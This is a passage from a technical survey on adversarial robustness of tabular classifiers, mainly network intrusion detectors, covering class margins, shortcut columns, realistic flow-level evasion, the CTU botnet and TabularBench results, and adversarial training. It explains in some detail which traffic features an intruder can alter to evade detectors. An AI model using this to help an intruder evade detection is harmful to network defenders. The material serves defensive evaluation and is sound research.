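Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, measured the same distance on 13 tables with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. They also measured the average ℓ∞ change needed to fool an ordinary decision tree. Five of the tables with numerical columns show how widely the distances vary:

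| Table | Records | Closest pair of different classes | Average change that fools a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere, radar returns | 351 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| Spam, word frequencies | 4,601 | 0.000063 | 0.00 |

Ionosphere is the most useful case because it contains sensor data. Its closest pair is 0.80 apart, so a classifier could in principle be right on every record under any budget below 0.40. The MLP that Bertsimas and colleagues trained on it lost 75 points of accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Their scaling is unknown, but 0.1 is far enough below 0.40 that narrow class margins are an unlikely explanation for the drop.

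The distance between the closest pair can also be misleading, because it depends on only two records and a larger table has more chances of containing a very close pair. The spam table has by far the smallest distance, but the MLP trained on it lost 52 points, compared with 75 on ionosphere. The distribution of distances from each record to its nearest record of another class is more informative.

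Skewed features can make margins look narrower than they are in practice. If a word appears often in a few emails and not at all in most, nearly all the values in its column are near zero, which may explain the tiny distance in the spam table. A few very long flows have the same effect on a duration column. The experimenter should therefore convert the closest distances back to seconds or volts before deciding that the classes are that close.

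A model can also have a narrow margin even when the data allow a wider one. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points and two features. Splitting on one feature classifies eight points correctly, but all ten lie so close to the split that an attacker can reduce the accuracy to zero. Splitting on the other feature classifies seven correctly, and an attacker can't change any of those seven classifications. Ordinary training chooses the first split because its clean accuracy is higher.

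An evaluator can separate these cases by comparing each record's distance to the model's boundary with its distance to the nearest record of another class. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a version for linear classifiers, in which adversarial examples exist if a record's margin is larger under the true classifier than under the model. If the model's boundary is much closer than half the distance to the other class, there is room for improvement. If it is about half that distance away, a better model can gain little at that budget.

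For HIGGS, real overlap between classes seems likely, since Chen and colleagues' model classified only 76% of unmodified records correctly. Overlap is a poor explanation for Sensorless, where the model classified almost all unmodified records correctly but small changes still caused errors.

### Shortcut columns and duplicate rows

A shortcut column predicts the label almost by itself, often because of how researchers collected the data. Nassiri and colleagues looked for such columns by finding the single threshold on each one that best separated benign from malicious traffic. In N-BaIoT, one measure of packet timing reached 98.9% accuracy, and every other column scored below 92%. In CIC-IDS2017, seven columns exceeded the study's 97% cutoff, all describing packet or segment lengths.

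These figures show that the shortcuts exist, but not that they cause the drop. A shortcut makes a model fragile if the two classes have close values in that column, since the attacker then needs only a small change to cross the threshold. If benign traffic has values near 0 and malicious traffic near 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot cross the gap, and the shortcut makes the model look more robust.

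On N-BaIoT, the timing column is probably not the main cause of the drop. Nassiri and colleagues removed it before their experiments, and the attack still did far more damage than random noise. However, removing one column may not remove its information. For example, a model can recover the average packet length from total bytes and packet counts if both remain, so related columns should be removed as a group.

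Duplicate rows inflate clean accuracy, which makes the drop under attack look larger. About 41% of the N-BaIoT rows were exact repeats, so a random split would put copies of many rows in both the training and the test data. Suppose 410 of 1,000 test rows are copies of training rows, and a model classifies all of those correctly but only 90% of the others. Its clean accuracy is then 94.1% instead of 90%. If accuracy under attack is 30% on both groups, the duplicates raise the measured drop from 60 to about 64 percentage points.

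In this example, duplicates account for only a small part of the loss. They can matter more if one fragile record appears thousands of times, because every copy counts as a separate success for the attacker. Nassiri and colleagues removed all exact duplicates before sampling, so repeated rows do not explain their results either.

### Fragility to any noise

Some models change their predictions after almost any disturbance of the given size. The noise control shows that this happens for TabICL on CIC-IDS2017 at ε = 0.50, but not why. The decision boundary may be close to the inputs in many directions, or independent noise may break relations between columns that the model relies on.

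A model that resists random noise can still fail under attack. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on samples that a generator network had placed near the decision boundary. Every model with ordinary training lost all its performance on these samples. Small Gaussian noise did not affect the random forest, because it did not push inputs across the trees' thresholds.

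Training with noise doesn't solve the problem either. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the expected effect of zero-mean noise on a weighted sum is zero, so most noisy training examples are hardly more difficult than the originals.

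A high noise rate therefore calls for a separate remedy, such as a smoother model or better handling of missing and drifting sensors.

### A budget that changes the true class

An attack counts as successful when the model's answer changes and the record's label stays the same. With a large enough budget, the label should sometimes change too. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define the smallest class-changing perturbation of a record x with true class y as

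ε*(x) = min ‖Δ‖ such that the true class of x + Δ is valid and differs from y

If ε exceeds ε*(x), a changed prediction may be correct, and a model whose prediction never changes within the budget must sometimes be wrong.

They demonstrated this with handwritten digits by asking people to label the changed images. At ε = 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 37% of the images changed by a program and 88% of those the researchers changed by hand. One model had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy on the original labels under any change of that size, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-changed images.

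Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on what the label describes. If it describes the row itself, as when a rule defines an overload by a current limit, a large enough change to the row also changes the true label, and the new prediction is correct. If the label describes something outside the row, it may stay the same. Traffic from an infected device is still malicious when its packet sizes look ordinary, and tampering with a gas sensor does not change the gas. But if the changed row is identical to a genuine row of the other class, no model can use those features to tell the two apart. Better training cannot prevent this error, so the defender needs another measurement.

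The distance between classes limits robust accuracy. To find the limit for an attack budget ε, the experimenter removes as few records as possible until all remaining records of different classes are more than 2ε apart. No classifier can be correct under attack on a larger share of the table than the share that remains. Moshkovitz and colleagues separated the classes by about 0.1 on eight of the 13 tables by removing at most 12% of the records in each. At a budget just under 0.05, some classifier could therefore be correct under attack on at least 88% of the records in each of these eight tables. Four of them contain only yes-or-no columns, where any difference counts as 1, so the result is less informative about sensor data.

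In sensor tables, a large perturbation budget, such as 0.3 of each column's range, could plausibly cause the drop by changing the correct labels of some records. Confirming this would require experts to relabel the perturbed records without seeing the original labels.

### The order of tests

The cheapest tests come first because they can show that a later one is unnecessary:

| Test | Result to look for | Likely cause |
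|---|---|---|
| 1. Random noise of the same size | Noise does nearly as much damage as the attack | General fragility, or a budget that is too large |
| 2. Accuracy at many values of ε | Accuracy collapses at a very small ε | A decision boundary close to the data |
| 3. Ablation of columns | One group of columns accounts for most of the damage | A shortcut |
| 4. Distance to the nearest record of another class | Many distances are below 2ε | Narrow class margins or changed labels |
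| 5. Off-distribution check | Changed rows break the usual relations between columns | Reliance on correlated readings |

The noise control should include both independent noise and noise that follows the correlations in the data.

For the second test, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy over a range of budgets and estimates each record's distance from the decision boundary by bisection. Bisection starts with one budget at which the attack fails and one at which it succeeds, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half in which the attack goes from failing to succeeding. Eight steps narrow an interval from 0 to 0.4 down to about 0.002. The paper also checks its results with an attack that does not use gradients. The distances are upper estimates, since a stronger attack might succeed with a smaller change to the record.

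Yadav and colleagues found that kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to training records, generally lost accuracy more gradually than ordinary neural networks. The second test is therefore worth running on another type of model. If two models have similar clean accuracy but lose very different amounts of it under equally strong attacks, the data alone cannot be the cause.

Column ablation can mean three different tests. Freezing a column during the attack measures how much the attacker needs it. Attacking only that column measures how much damage the attacker can do by changing it alone. Retraining without the column shows whether the model develops another weakness. Correlated columns should be tested together in each case, because an attacker who loses one can often use another in its place.

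The fourth test must use the same scaling and norm as the attack. Nassiri and colleagues computed similar distances to find hard records, but they used the ℓ2 norm on features before standardisation, which gives more influence to columns with larger numerical scales. The models still correctly classified at least 99.4% of the tenth of N-BaIoT test rows closest to the other class, so closeness by this measure did not make rows hard to classify. These rows were unmodified, so the result does not measure accuracy under attack.

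The last test is whether the changed rows look like real data. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) compares each changed row with real rows of the class that the model now predicts, because a row can look ordinary in the table as a whole and still be very unusual for its new class. In the two-sensor example, the changed readings might be common among faulty motors but rare among healthy ones.

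The result depends on the choice of anomaly detector. Checking each column separately would miss the two-sensor attack, since each reading moved by only 0.2 standard deviations. Itzhakev and colleagues note that isolation forests, which look for rows that are easy to separate from the rest, find extreme outliers but are less sensitive to subtle inconsistencies. They consider autoencoders better suited to relations between columns. When the relation is a known formula, such as body mass index computed from height and weight, the experimenter can check it directly. The experimenter should also run the detector on genuine test rows, because a 30% anomaly rate among changed rows means little if it also flags 25% of genuine rows.

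## Checking whether an attack on an intrusion detector could be real traffic

A changed row can look ordinary by every statistical measure and still describe traffic that nobody could send. A drop in an intrusion detector's accuracy is a security threat only if an intruder can send packets that produce the changed rows and still carry out the intrusion.

The feature space is the table of numbers that the model reads, and the problem space is the set of real objects from which software computes those numbers, here network traffic. Simonetto and colleagues write this conversion as a function φ, which turns a real object z into a row x = φ(z). Computing φ is easy, since the detector's software does it for every connection. An attacker who has found a useful row x has to do the reverse and find traffic z for which φ(z) = x, but for many rows no such traffic exists. Researchers call this the inverse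 feature-mapping problem.

### From packets to a row

In *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026) explain that a monitoring program writes one flow record for all the packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol. Detectors increasingly depend on these records because encryption hides the packets' contents.

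Several columns in a row come from the same packets. Suppose an invented malicious flow has 40 packets, 12,000 bytes in total and a duration of 20 seconds. The program divides 12,000 by 40 to get a mean packet size of 300 bytes, and 40 by 20 to get a rate of 2 packets per second. An attack in feature space may change each column by 5%, and the model's gradient favours more packets, a larger mean, fewer bytes, a longer duration and a lower rate. The table compares the result with two more realistic versions:

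| Feature | Original | Free changes | Repaired row | Original packets plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets | 40 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Total bytes | 12,000 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 12,600 |
| Mean packet size (bytes) | 300 | 315 | 271.4 | 300 |
| Duration (s) | 20 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Packets per second | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

No traffic can produce the row with free changes, because its values are inconsistent. Its 42 packets with a mean size of 315 bytes would add up to 13,230 bytes, but the total is 11,400. The rate is also wrong, since 42 packets in 21 seconds is 2.0 per second.

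The repaired row has a recomputed mean and rate, so its arithmetic is correct, but it has 600 fewer bytes than the original. If the original bytes carried stolen files, the intruder may have to leave some of them out. The flow in the last column has all 40 original packets plus two more of 300 bytes each. This raises the total and leaves the mean unchanged, but the attack required a lower total and a higher mean, so the model might well still classify this flow as malicious.

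*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) sorts common flow features by how much an outside attacker controls them. The attacker can directly influence the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Total packets, total bytes and rates depend on these. The attacker cannot change the number of packets and bytes that come back, the ports or the protocol.

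This is a useful starting point, but the reply columns are not really independent of the others. Under TCP, the receiving machine acknowledges what it receives, so extra packets in one direction usually cause extra packets in the other. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026). They also define four kinds of constraint on an attack in problem space:

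- The attacker must have a way to make the change.
- The changed object must keep its original function.
- The change must survive preprocessing, such as the steps that turn packets into a row.
- The result must look plausible.

The domain constraints used in CAA mostly cover what values a row may have. They say much less about whether the attack still works.

### Three levels of realism

Studies of attacks on intrusion detectors differ in what they let the attacker change:

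| Level | What the attacker changes | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Free changes | Any column, within ε | The model has a weakness near real records |
| Constrained changes | Permitted columns, subject to known rules | The model accepts a malicious row that breaks none of those rules |
| Generated traffic | The packets themselves | The detector misses traffic that someone could send, provided the traffic still does its work |

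The evasion experiments on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT change feature values freely, which is why Nassiri and colleagues describe their result as a "model-space vulnerability".

Constrained changes are a compromise between realism and effort. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) calls them an established way to approximate realistic evasion without building a full attack in problem space. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues rely on work by Dyrmishi and others, who found problem-space attacks demanding to run and suggested constrained feature-space attacks as an easier alternative. The compromise is reasonable for comparing many models, but the results depend on the list of rules. A missing rule lets impossible rows count as successes, and a rule that is too strict excludes traffic that an intruder could send.

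Generated traffic needs a further check because a perturbation may not survive being turned into packets. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) used FGSM to alter representations of traffic in memory, but the adversarial effect weakened or disappeared when the results were saved as packet-capture files and read back. Saving may round away part of the change because packets have whole numbers of bytes and fixed formats. Testing only the version in memory would have overstated how effective the attack was once saved as traffic.

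A defender can work through the levels, starting with the one that takes the least work. If a strong attack that can change features freely does little harm, even at budgets large enough to cover anything an intruder could do, more realistic attacks within those budgets should do little harm too. If it does a lot of harm, the defender adds the rules and runs the attack again. Only the rows that still succeed need to be tested as traffic on an isolated network, where the defender checks that the monitoring program produces the expected row, that the detector misses it, and that the malicious function still works.

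### The dispute over unrealistic attackers

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe an attacker by their power over the target system. This includes knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector's output, and what they call manipulation depth, which is whether the attacker alters the traffic or edits the features directly. Nassiri and colleagues cite the paper for showing that many evaluations of intrusion detectors make unrealistic assumptions about the attacker.

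The assumption that an intruder can edit features directly is the hardest of these to justify. The monitoring program computes the features on the defender's equipment, after the packets have left the intruder's control. To change a feature directly, the intruder would have to break into that program or the detector. An intruder with that access would have little need for adversarial examples, because they could switch the detector off.

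Apruzzese and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who already controls at least one device inside the monitored network and wants to keep that access without being noticed. This attacker can change what the device sends, but has no automatic access to the model, its training data or its scores.

Researchers who work with traffic accept the criticism of direct feature editing but argue that evasion is still possible without it. *PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds adversarial traffic step by step from packet-level features and checks at each stage that it keeps the meaning of the original attack. It reports an average evasion success rate of 92.78% on three public datasets. If this result holds up, the need to build valid traffic does not reliably protect detectors from evasion.

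The figure comes from tests of detection models on datasets, so it doesn't measure how often an intrusion would succeed against an operating network. Checking the meaning of the traffic also provides weaker evidence than showing that the attack reaches a live machine and has its intended effect. El Mahdaouy and colleagues report that researchers have found labelling errors in CIC-IDS2017, one of the three datasets, and an artificial separation in time between its benign and malicious traffic. Evading a model trained on such data may be easier or harder than evading one trained on traffic from a real network.

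*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes two other traffic-level attacks, DiffuPac and ETA. Neither needs to query the target, but both need training data that resemble the victim's network traffic. An outsider may find it harder to get such data than to run the attack.

Debicha and colleagues also assume the attacker is an outsider. They ran a transfer attack against four types of model on two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. All four models had precision and recall above 90% on unmodified traffic. The attack lowered the average detection rate to 49% for a nearest-neighbour model and 64% for XGBoost, with the other two models in between. The loss varied widely by type of intrusion. XGBoost's detection of one kind of flooding attack fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on the other.

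The paper's method changes values in flow rows and then restricts them to valid ranges, so its results belong with those on constrained changes, even though its title refers to traffic generation. The results are only indirect evidence about tabular neural networks, because none of the four models is a neural network. The researchers also gave the attacker one half of each dataset and the defender the other half. A real outsider who imitates a network from public information would probably have data less like the defender's, so the attack might transfer less well.

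### The CTU botnet models

The most detailed results on a constrained attack come from CTU-13, a dataset of ordinary and botnet traffic from a university campus. A botnet is a group of infected machines that an intruder controls remotely. Each row has 756 features, which summarise packets, bytes and durations for commonly used ports. The attacker may change 432 of these features, but the altered row must satisfy 360 constraints. Some prevent the attacker from reducing the number of connections, and others enforce network protocol limits, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes.

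In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 against three architectures with ordinary training. TabTransformer kept an accuracy of 95.3% on botnet rows and RLN kept 94.0%, while VIME fell to 40.8%. They describe TabTransformer and RLN as completely robust on this dataset.

The 2024 paper repeats all three figures and adds two architectures, STG and TabNet. It also reports what happened when the researchers ran MOEVA, the search component of CAA, for longer. The table gives accuracy on botnet rows, in percent, with the approximate number of model queries per row:

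| Architecture | Before attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 97.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 95.1 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| TabNet | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

RLN's 94% reflected a search that had stopped too early. The 2023 preprint's own test with 40,000 queries reduced RLN to 1.0%, which contradicts the description of RLN as completely robust. RLN and VIME differed in the original comparison mostly because they required different amounts of searching.

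All five models had clean accuracy within three points of one another and faced the same constraints, so neither clean accuracy nor the constraints alone explain which models withstood the attack. The gradient attack CAPGD failed against all five, including TabNet, which the search attack defeated completely.

The results for TabTransformer and STG are still unexplained. Both models may rely on the 324 features that the attacker cannot change, or on connection counts that the attacker can only increase. This explanation would fit STG especially well, because its gates might have switched off most of the features that the attacker can change. When the budget rose from 0.5 to 5, STG's accuracy stayed at 95.3%. TabTransformer's fell to 86.5%, so it must depend at least partly on features that the attacker can change.

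Alternatively, MOEVA may have received no useful signal. If a model gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 100% for every botnet row, small improvements in the attack do not show up in that number, so it cannot guide the search. Letting the attacker also change the fixed features would help distinguish the explanations. If accuracy then collapsed, the restrictions were probably protecting the model, but if it stayed at 95.3%, the attack itself would be suspect.

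These results all come from constrained changes, so even TabNet's 0% doesn't prove that a botnet could hide. Each row combines traffic from many connections, and the intruder would have to adjust them together. The rule against reducing connections is meant to preserve the botnet's activity, but it doesn't guarantee that the infected machines still receive their instructions. TabNet's result is still a good reason to test that detector with real traffic or choose another.

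### What an intruder can know and query

An outsider can guess many of the features a detector uses, though guessing the model's weights is much harder. Debicha and colleagues point out that duration, packet counts and byte counts are standard measurements in widely used monitoring programs and in published research. Keeping the feature list secret therefore gives limited protection.

The feedback an intruder gets depends on how the defender uses the detector. If the detector blocks connections, the intruder can see which ones fail, although connections can also fail for other reasons. If it only sends alerts to analysts, the intruder may learn nothing until someone responds. The intruder normally does not see the detector's output probability in either case.

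This matters for the CTU results because MOEVA needs the model's probabilities, although the 2023 preprint says in one place that its query attacker collects only yes-or-no outputs. An intruder who sees only which connections are blocked would have less information than the attack that defeated RLN used, and would have to send thousands of suspicious flows to collect it.

In the preprint, Simonetto and colleagues also tested attackers who could not query the target. They defined five levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to having only similar data, and tested each with and without knowledge of the constraints. On CTU, transfer attacks failed against all three architectures, even when the attacker had the full training set. VIME was therefore very vulnerable to white-box attacks but not to attacks transferred from a substitute model.

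This contrasts with the transfer attacks of Debicha and colleagues, which worked on all four of their models. Their detectors used only 13 features, three of which the attacker could change directly, while the CTU models used 756 features with hundreds of constraints. The models, datasets and attacks also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Neither study establishes whether transfer would work on another network, so a defender should test it with substitute models trained on data an outsider could realistically collect.

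### Mistakes that overstate or understate the threat

An evaluation can overstate the threat by counting impossible rows as successes, or by perturbing benign traffic, which an intruder has little reason to disguise and usually doesn't control. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* avoids the second problem by changing only the attack flows. It moves them towards the average benign flow, and ε sets how far. At ε = 1, all attack flows have the same values in the changeable columns, even if one is a port scan and another is a password attack. It is doubtful that either attack would still work, so results at smaller values of ε are more informative.

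Evading the detector with one flow also doesn't necessarily hide an intrusion. El Mahdaouy and colleagues note that evidence of an attack is often spread across many flows and machines over minutes or days. A system that examines this evidence together may detect an intruder whose individual flows all look benign. But most published detectors classify each flow separately, so the evasion of single flows is a serious problem for them.

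An evaluation that counts only missed attacks can understate the threat. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* warns that a model that labelled everything as an attack would appear perfectly robust. Suppose a network has a million benign flows and 100 malicious ones a day. A detector that flags 1% of the benign flows produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and analysts may miss the real attacks among them. The robust accuracies on CTU cover only botnet rows, so readers also need the false-alarm rate at the same decision threshold to interpret them.

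A perturbation budget can also be too small. Intruders may be able to change the timing of their traffic by much more than ε allows without disrupting the intrusion, so a detector that withstands small changes to every column may fail against a large change to one. Rules that treat some features as fixed can also be too strict. An intruder can't directly control the reply columns when the other machine belongs to the victim, but a botnet operator may control both ends of the connection.

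Finally, the reported clean accuracy may be too high. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list several causes, including random splits that mix earlier and later traffic, and scaling that uses statistics from the test data. Detectors perform substantially worse on later traffic or on another network. A detector with 99% clean accuracy on a benchmark may therefore miss many ordinary attacks after deployment, in which case an intruder would not need adversarial examples to get past it.

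## Training an intrusion detector to resist perturbation

If a detector misses malicious flows that have been slightly altered, a defender can train it differently. The main way to do this is adversarial training, which trains the model on flows altered to evade it. Other defences penalise unstable internal layers, add synthetic records, alter the examples given to a foundation model, or replace the model with a different type.

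### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training rows. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each row:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over training rows x with labels y, and Δ(x) is, as before, the set of valid changes within the budget. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the change that most harms the current model. In the outer minimisation, the defender adjusts the weights until even that change does little harm. Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a neural network, so training alternates between a few steps of an attack and one ordinary update of the weights. A model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only attacks of that kind.

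For flow records, one training step could look like this:

1. Take a batch of benign and malicious flows.
2. Run a gradient attack on the malicious flows, using the current weights and leaving immutable columns alone.
3. Recompute dependent columns such as means and rates, and restore the original row if the result still breaks a rule.
4. Compute the loss on both the original and the altered flows.
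5. Update the weights to reduce that loss.

The constraints enter at steps 2 and 3. In the FGSM example, unconstrained changes of up to 0.05 per column cut the linear classifier's score for the malicious flow from 0.20 to −0.025, but they also shortened the flow and removed 5,000 bytes. Suppose the intruder can only add packets, each carrying at least 40 bytes. The worst valid change then adds ten packets and 400 bytes, which gives the row (0.40, 0.35, 0.504) and a score of 0.104. Training on the unconstrained version would teach the model to resist a flow that this intruder cannot send.

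The update then moves each weight in proportion to the altered row's value in that column. With a learning rate of 0.1, the altered flow's score rises from 0.104 to 0.177. But the same update raises the scores of similar benign flows. The score of one lasting 6 seconds, with 70 packets and 50,000 bytes, rises from −0.05 to 0.02, making it a false alarm. Benign flows in the batch push the weights the other way, so the trained weights are a compromise between catching altered attacks and passing benign flows, which can reduce clean accuracy.

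### The cost in computation

Each step of a gradient attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps plus the weight update take about eleven times the computation of an ordinary update on the same rows. Measured training time can rise by less than that. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 minutes per pass through the training data for an ordinary network and 2.8 minutes with adversarial training. The comparison is loose because the ordinary network had wider layers than the proposed one. Both networks took 0.8 milliseconds to classify a flow, so adversarial training lengthened training but did not slow live detection.

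Search attacks take much more computation. At MOEVA's usual 10,000 queries per row, attacking all 143,000 training rows of the CTU botnet data would take 1.43 billion queries per pass. Attacking only the roughly 1,060 botnet rows would take fewer than 11 million. A defender could therefore train mostly with a gradient attack and occasionally add examples from a search attack on malicious rows.

### How TabularBench measures a defence

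*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the largest comparison of these defences for tabular networks. It covers the phishing, loan, intensive-care and CTU botnet data described earlier, plus a malware dataset on which every model already resisted the attack. It tests each of the five architectures from the CAA study under both ordinary and adversarial training, in each case with and without added data.

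The added data come from six methods. WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN and TVAE are generators that learn to imitate the training rows. A fifth generator, GOGGLE, also learns a graph of which columns depend on which, but the CTU results do not include it. The sixth method, Cutmix, builds a new row without a generator by taking half the columns from each of two real rows of the same class. This can break the relations in a flow record, for example by combining one flow's total bytes with another's packet count and mean.

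Every training batch contains equal numbers of synthetic and real rows. In adversarial training, the attack alters half of the synthetic rows and half of the real ones. Testing uses only real rows.

The benchmark's main accuracy columns cover only the class that an attacker wants to disguise, such as botnet traffic, so they report recall, the share of malicious rows that the model detects. The ID column gives recall on unmodified rows, CTR gives it under CAA, and ADV gives it under an attack that ignores the constraints. If an attack produces an invalid row, the benchmark restores the original and counts it as correctly classified. This is why the ordinary TabNet botnet detector has 96.1% accuracy under the unconstrained attack but 0% under CAA, which respects the constraints. The unconstrained attack apparently produced no valid successes, so the 96.1% is not evidence that the model is robust.

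Recall also hides part of the price of a defence. The phishing results show this, because Simonetto and colleagues separately list accuracy over both classes:

| Architecture | Clean accuracy, both classes: ordinary → adversarial training | Phishing recall under CAA: ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 94.0% → 93.1% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 94.5% → 93.3% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
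| VIME | 92.8% → 92.5% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 92.0% → 86.2% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
| TabNet | 94.6% → 70.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

TabTransformer, RLN and VIME gained 20 to 48 points under attack and lost about one point of clean accuracy or less. STG and TabNet have the highest recall under attack, but they raise many more false alarms. Their precision (the share of alarms that are correct) implies that STG flags about 22% of legitimate addresses after adversarial training, up from 9% before, and that TabNet flags about 59%. A model that labels more addresses as phishing is harder to evade, so part of their gain comes from a shifted threshold.

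### The botnet results

On CTU, the outcome depends heavily on the architecture. The table shows some of the 60 combinations. The false-alarm counts follow from the reported precision and recall on unmodified traffic, which has 407 botnet rows and about 54,700 benign ones.

| Architecture | Training | Added data | Botnet recall before → after CAA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIME | ordinary | none | 95.1% → 40.8% | 1 |
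| VIME | adversarial | none | 95.1% → 94.0% | 1 |
| VIME | adversarial | WGAN | 95.3% → 95.2% | 1 |
| RLN | ordinary | none | 97.8% → 94.0% | 88 |
| RLN | adversarial | none | 97.3% → 97.1% | 42 |
| RLN | adversarial | Cutmix | 95.3% → 95.3% | 0 |
| TabNet | ordinary | none | 96.1% → 0.0% | 17 |
| TabNet | adversarial | none | 0.2% → 0.2% | 1 |
| TabNet | ordinary | WGAN | 95.1% → 95.1% | 6 |
| TabTransformer | adversarial | CTGAN | 100% → 94.4% | about 52,600 |
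| STG | ordinary | none | 95.3% → 95.3% | 7 |
| STG | adversarial | TVAE | 98.3% → 98.3% | about 31,100 |

Adversarial training worked best on VIME, raising its recall under attack by 53 points without reducing clean recall or adding false alarms. RLN also improved, and its false alarms halved. CAA had not reduced the recall of TabTransformer or STG even with ordinary training, so there was no loss for adversarial training to recover.

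These figures come from CAA's default search. Even the ordinary RLN model looked almost fully robust against that search, until longer searches defeated it. The adversarially trained version should therefore be tested with the same longer searches before anyone relies on its 97.1%. So should the TabNet model with WGAN data, whose improvement from 0% to 95.1% without any adversarial training is surprisingly large.

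Adversarial training left TabNet able to detect only one of the 407 botnet rows, yet its overall accuracy was still 99.3% because almost all the traffic is benign. The rarity of botnet rows may explain this failure. If the attack makes them hard to distinguish from benign rows, a model can keep its average loss low by classifying everything as benign, since it will be wrong on fewer than 1% of rows. Giving more weight to errors on botnet rows would increase the loss from doing so.

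The opposite failure produces the benchmark's highest scores. Six CTU models have 100% recall under attack, but all six flag more than 99% of benign traffic. They are VIME with CTGAN or TVAE data, under both kinds of training, and adversarially trained TabNet with either data source. The benchmark's public ranking has the same problem. Its STG detector with the highest robust accuracy on CTU uses adversarial training and TVAE data, and it flags 57% of benign rows.

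A new threshold might make some of these models useful detectors. AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, measures how often a model scores a random malicious row higher than a random benign one. The TabNet model that detected one botnet row has an AUC of 0.978, and the VIME model with ordinary training and CTGAN data, which flags everything, has 0.972, so both still rank most traffic in the right order. Simonetto and colleagues tuned their models to maximise AUC, which would not have revealed a bad threshold. By contrast, TabTransformer with CTGAN data has an AUC of about 0.63, so no threshold would make it a good detector.

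Collapsed models also affect the benchmark's general finding that clean and robust accuracy become correlated after adversarial training. The benchmark reports a correlation of 1 on CTU. But a model that flags everything scores 100% on both measures and one that flags nothing scores 0% on both, which would produce a strong correlation regardless of how the useful models performed. A fairer comparison would set every model's threshold to the same false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% of benign validation traffic, and attack each model at that threshold.

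### When added data help

Adding synthetic data to adversarial training sometimes raises recall under attack substantially. On the loan data, VIME's recall under attack was 10.4% with adversarial training alone and 66.1% with TVAE data added. Precision barely changed, from 32.1% to 30.8%, so a higher proportion of false alarms doesn't explain the gain. On the phishing data, CTGAN data raised TabTransformer's recall under attack from 56.7% to 66.0%, and GOGGLE data raised RLN's from 56.2% to 66.1%.

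The same methods can also reduce robustness. GOGGLE lowered the robustness of the adversarially trained RLN loan model from 63.0% to 32.0%. For STG on phishing, every source of added data gave worse results than none, and Cutmix reduced recall under attack from 90.0% to 42.7%. On CTU, WGAN data lowered VIME's robustness from 40.8% to 22.9% with ordinary training, but gave it one of its best results with adversarial training.

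No method was best throughout, but Cutmix, the simplest, came first in seven of 20 combinations of architecture and dataset. To find out why WGAN data led to collapse on the loan data, Simonetto and colleagues compared the synthetic rows with those from generators that had worked. They found no cause in the distributions or with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. A defender therefore can't judge synthetic data by how realistic they look and has to train the detector with them, then check its recall under attack and its false alarms.

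The benchmark also tested larger budgets on the phishing data. At ε = 5, ten times the usual budget, TabNet with adversarial training alone fell to 0%, while the version with added data stayed above 40%. That budget is probably unrealistically large, but the difference suggests that added data can protect against larger changes than those in training.

### Penalising unstable layers

Adversarial training judges the network by its final answer. Nasir and colleagues propose also measuring how far an attack moves each hidden layer, and training the network to keep those movements small. They call the method LARAR. For layer l, the vulnerability score is

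LVS_l = average of ‖h_l(x') − h_l(x)‖ / ‖h_l(x)‖

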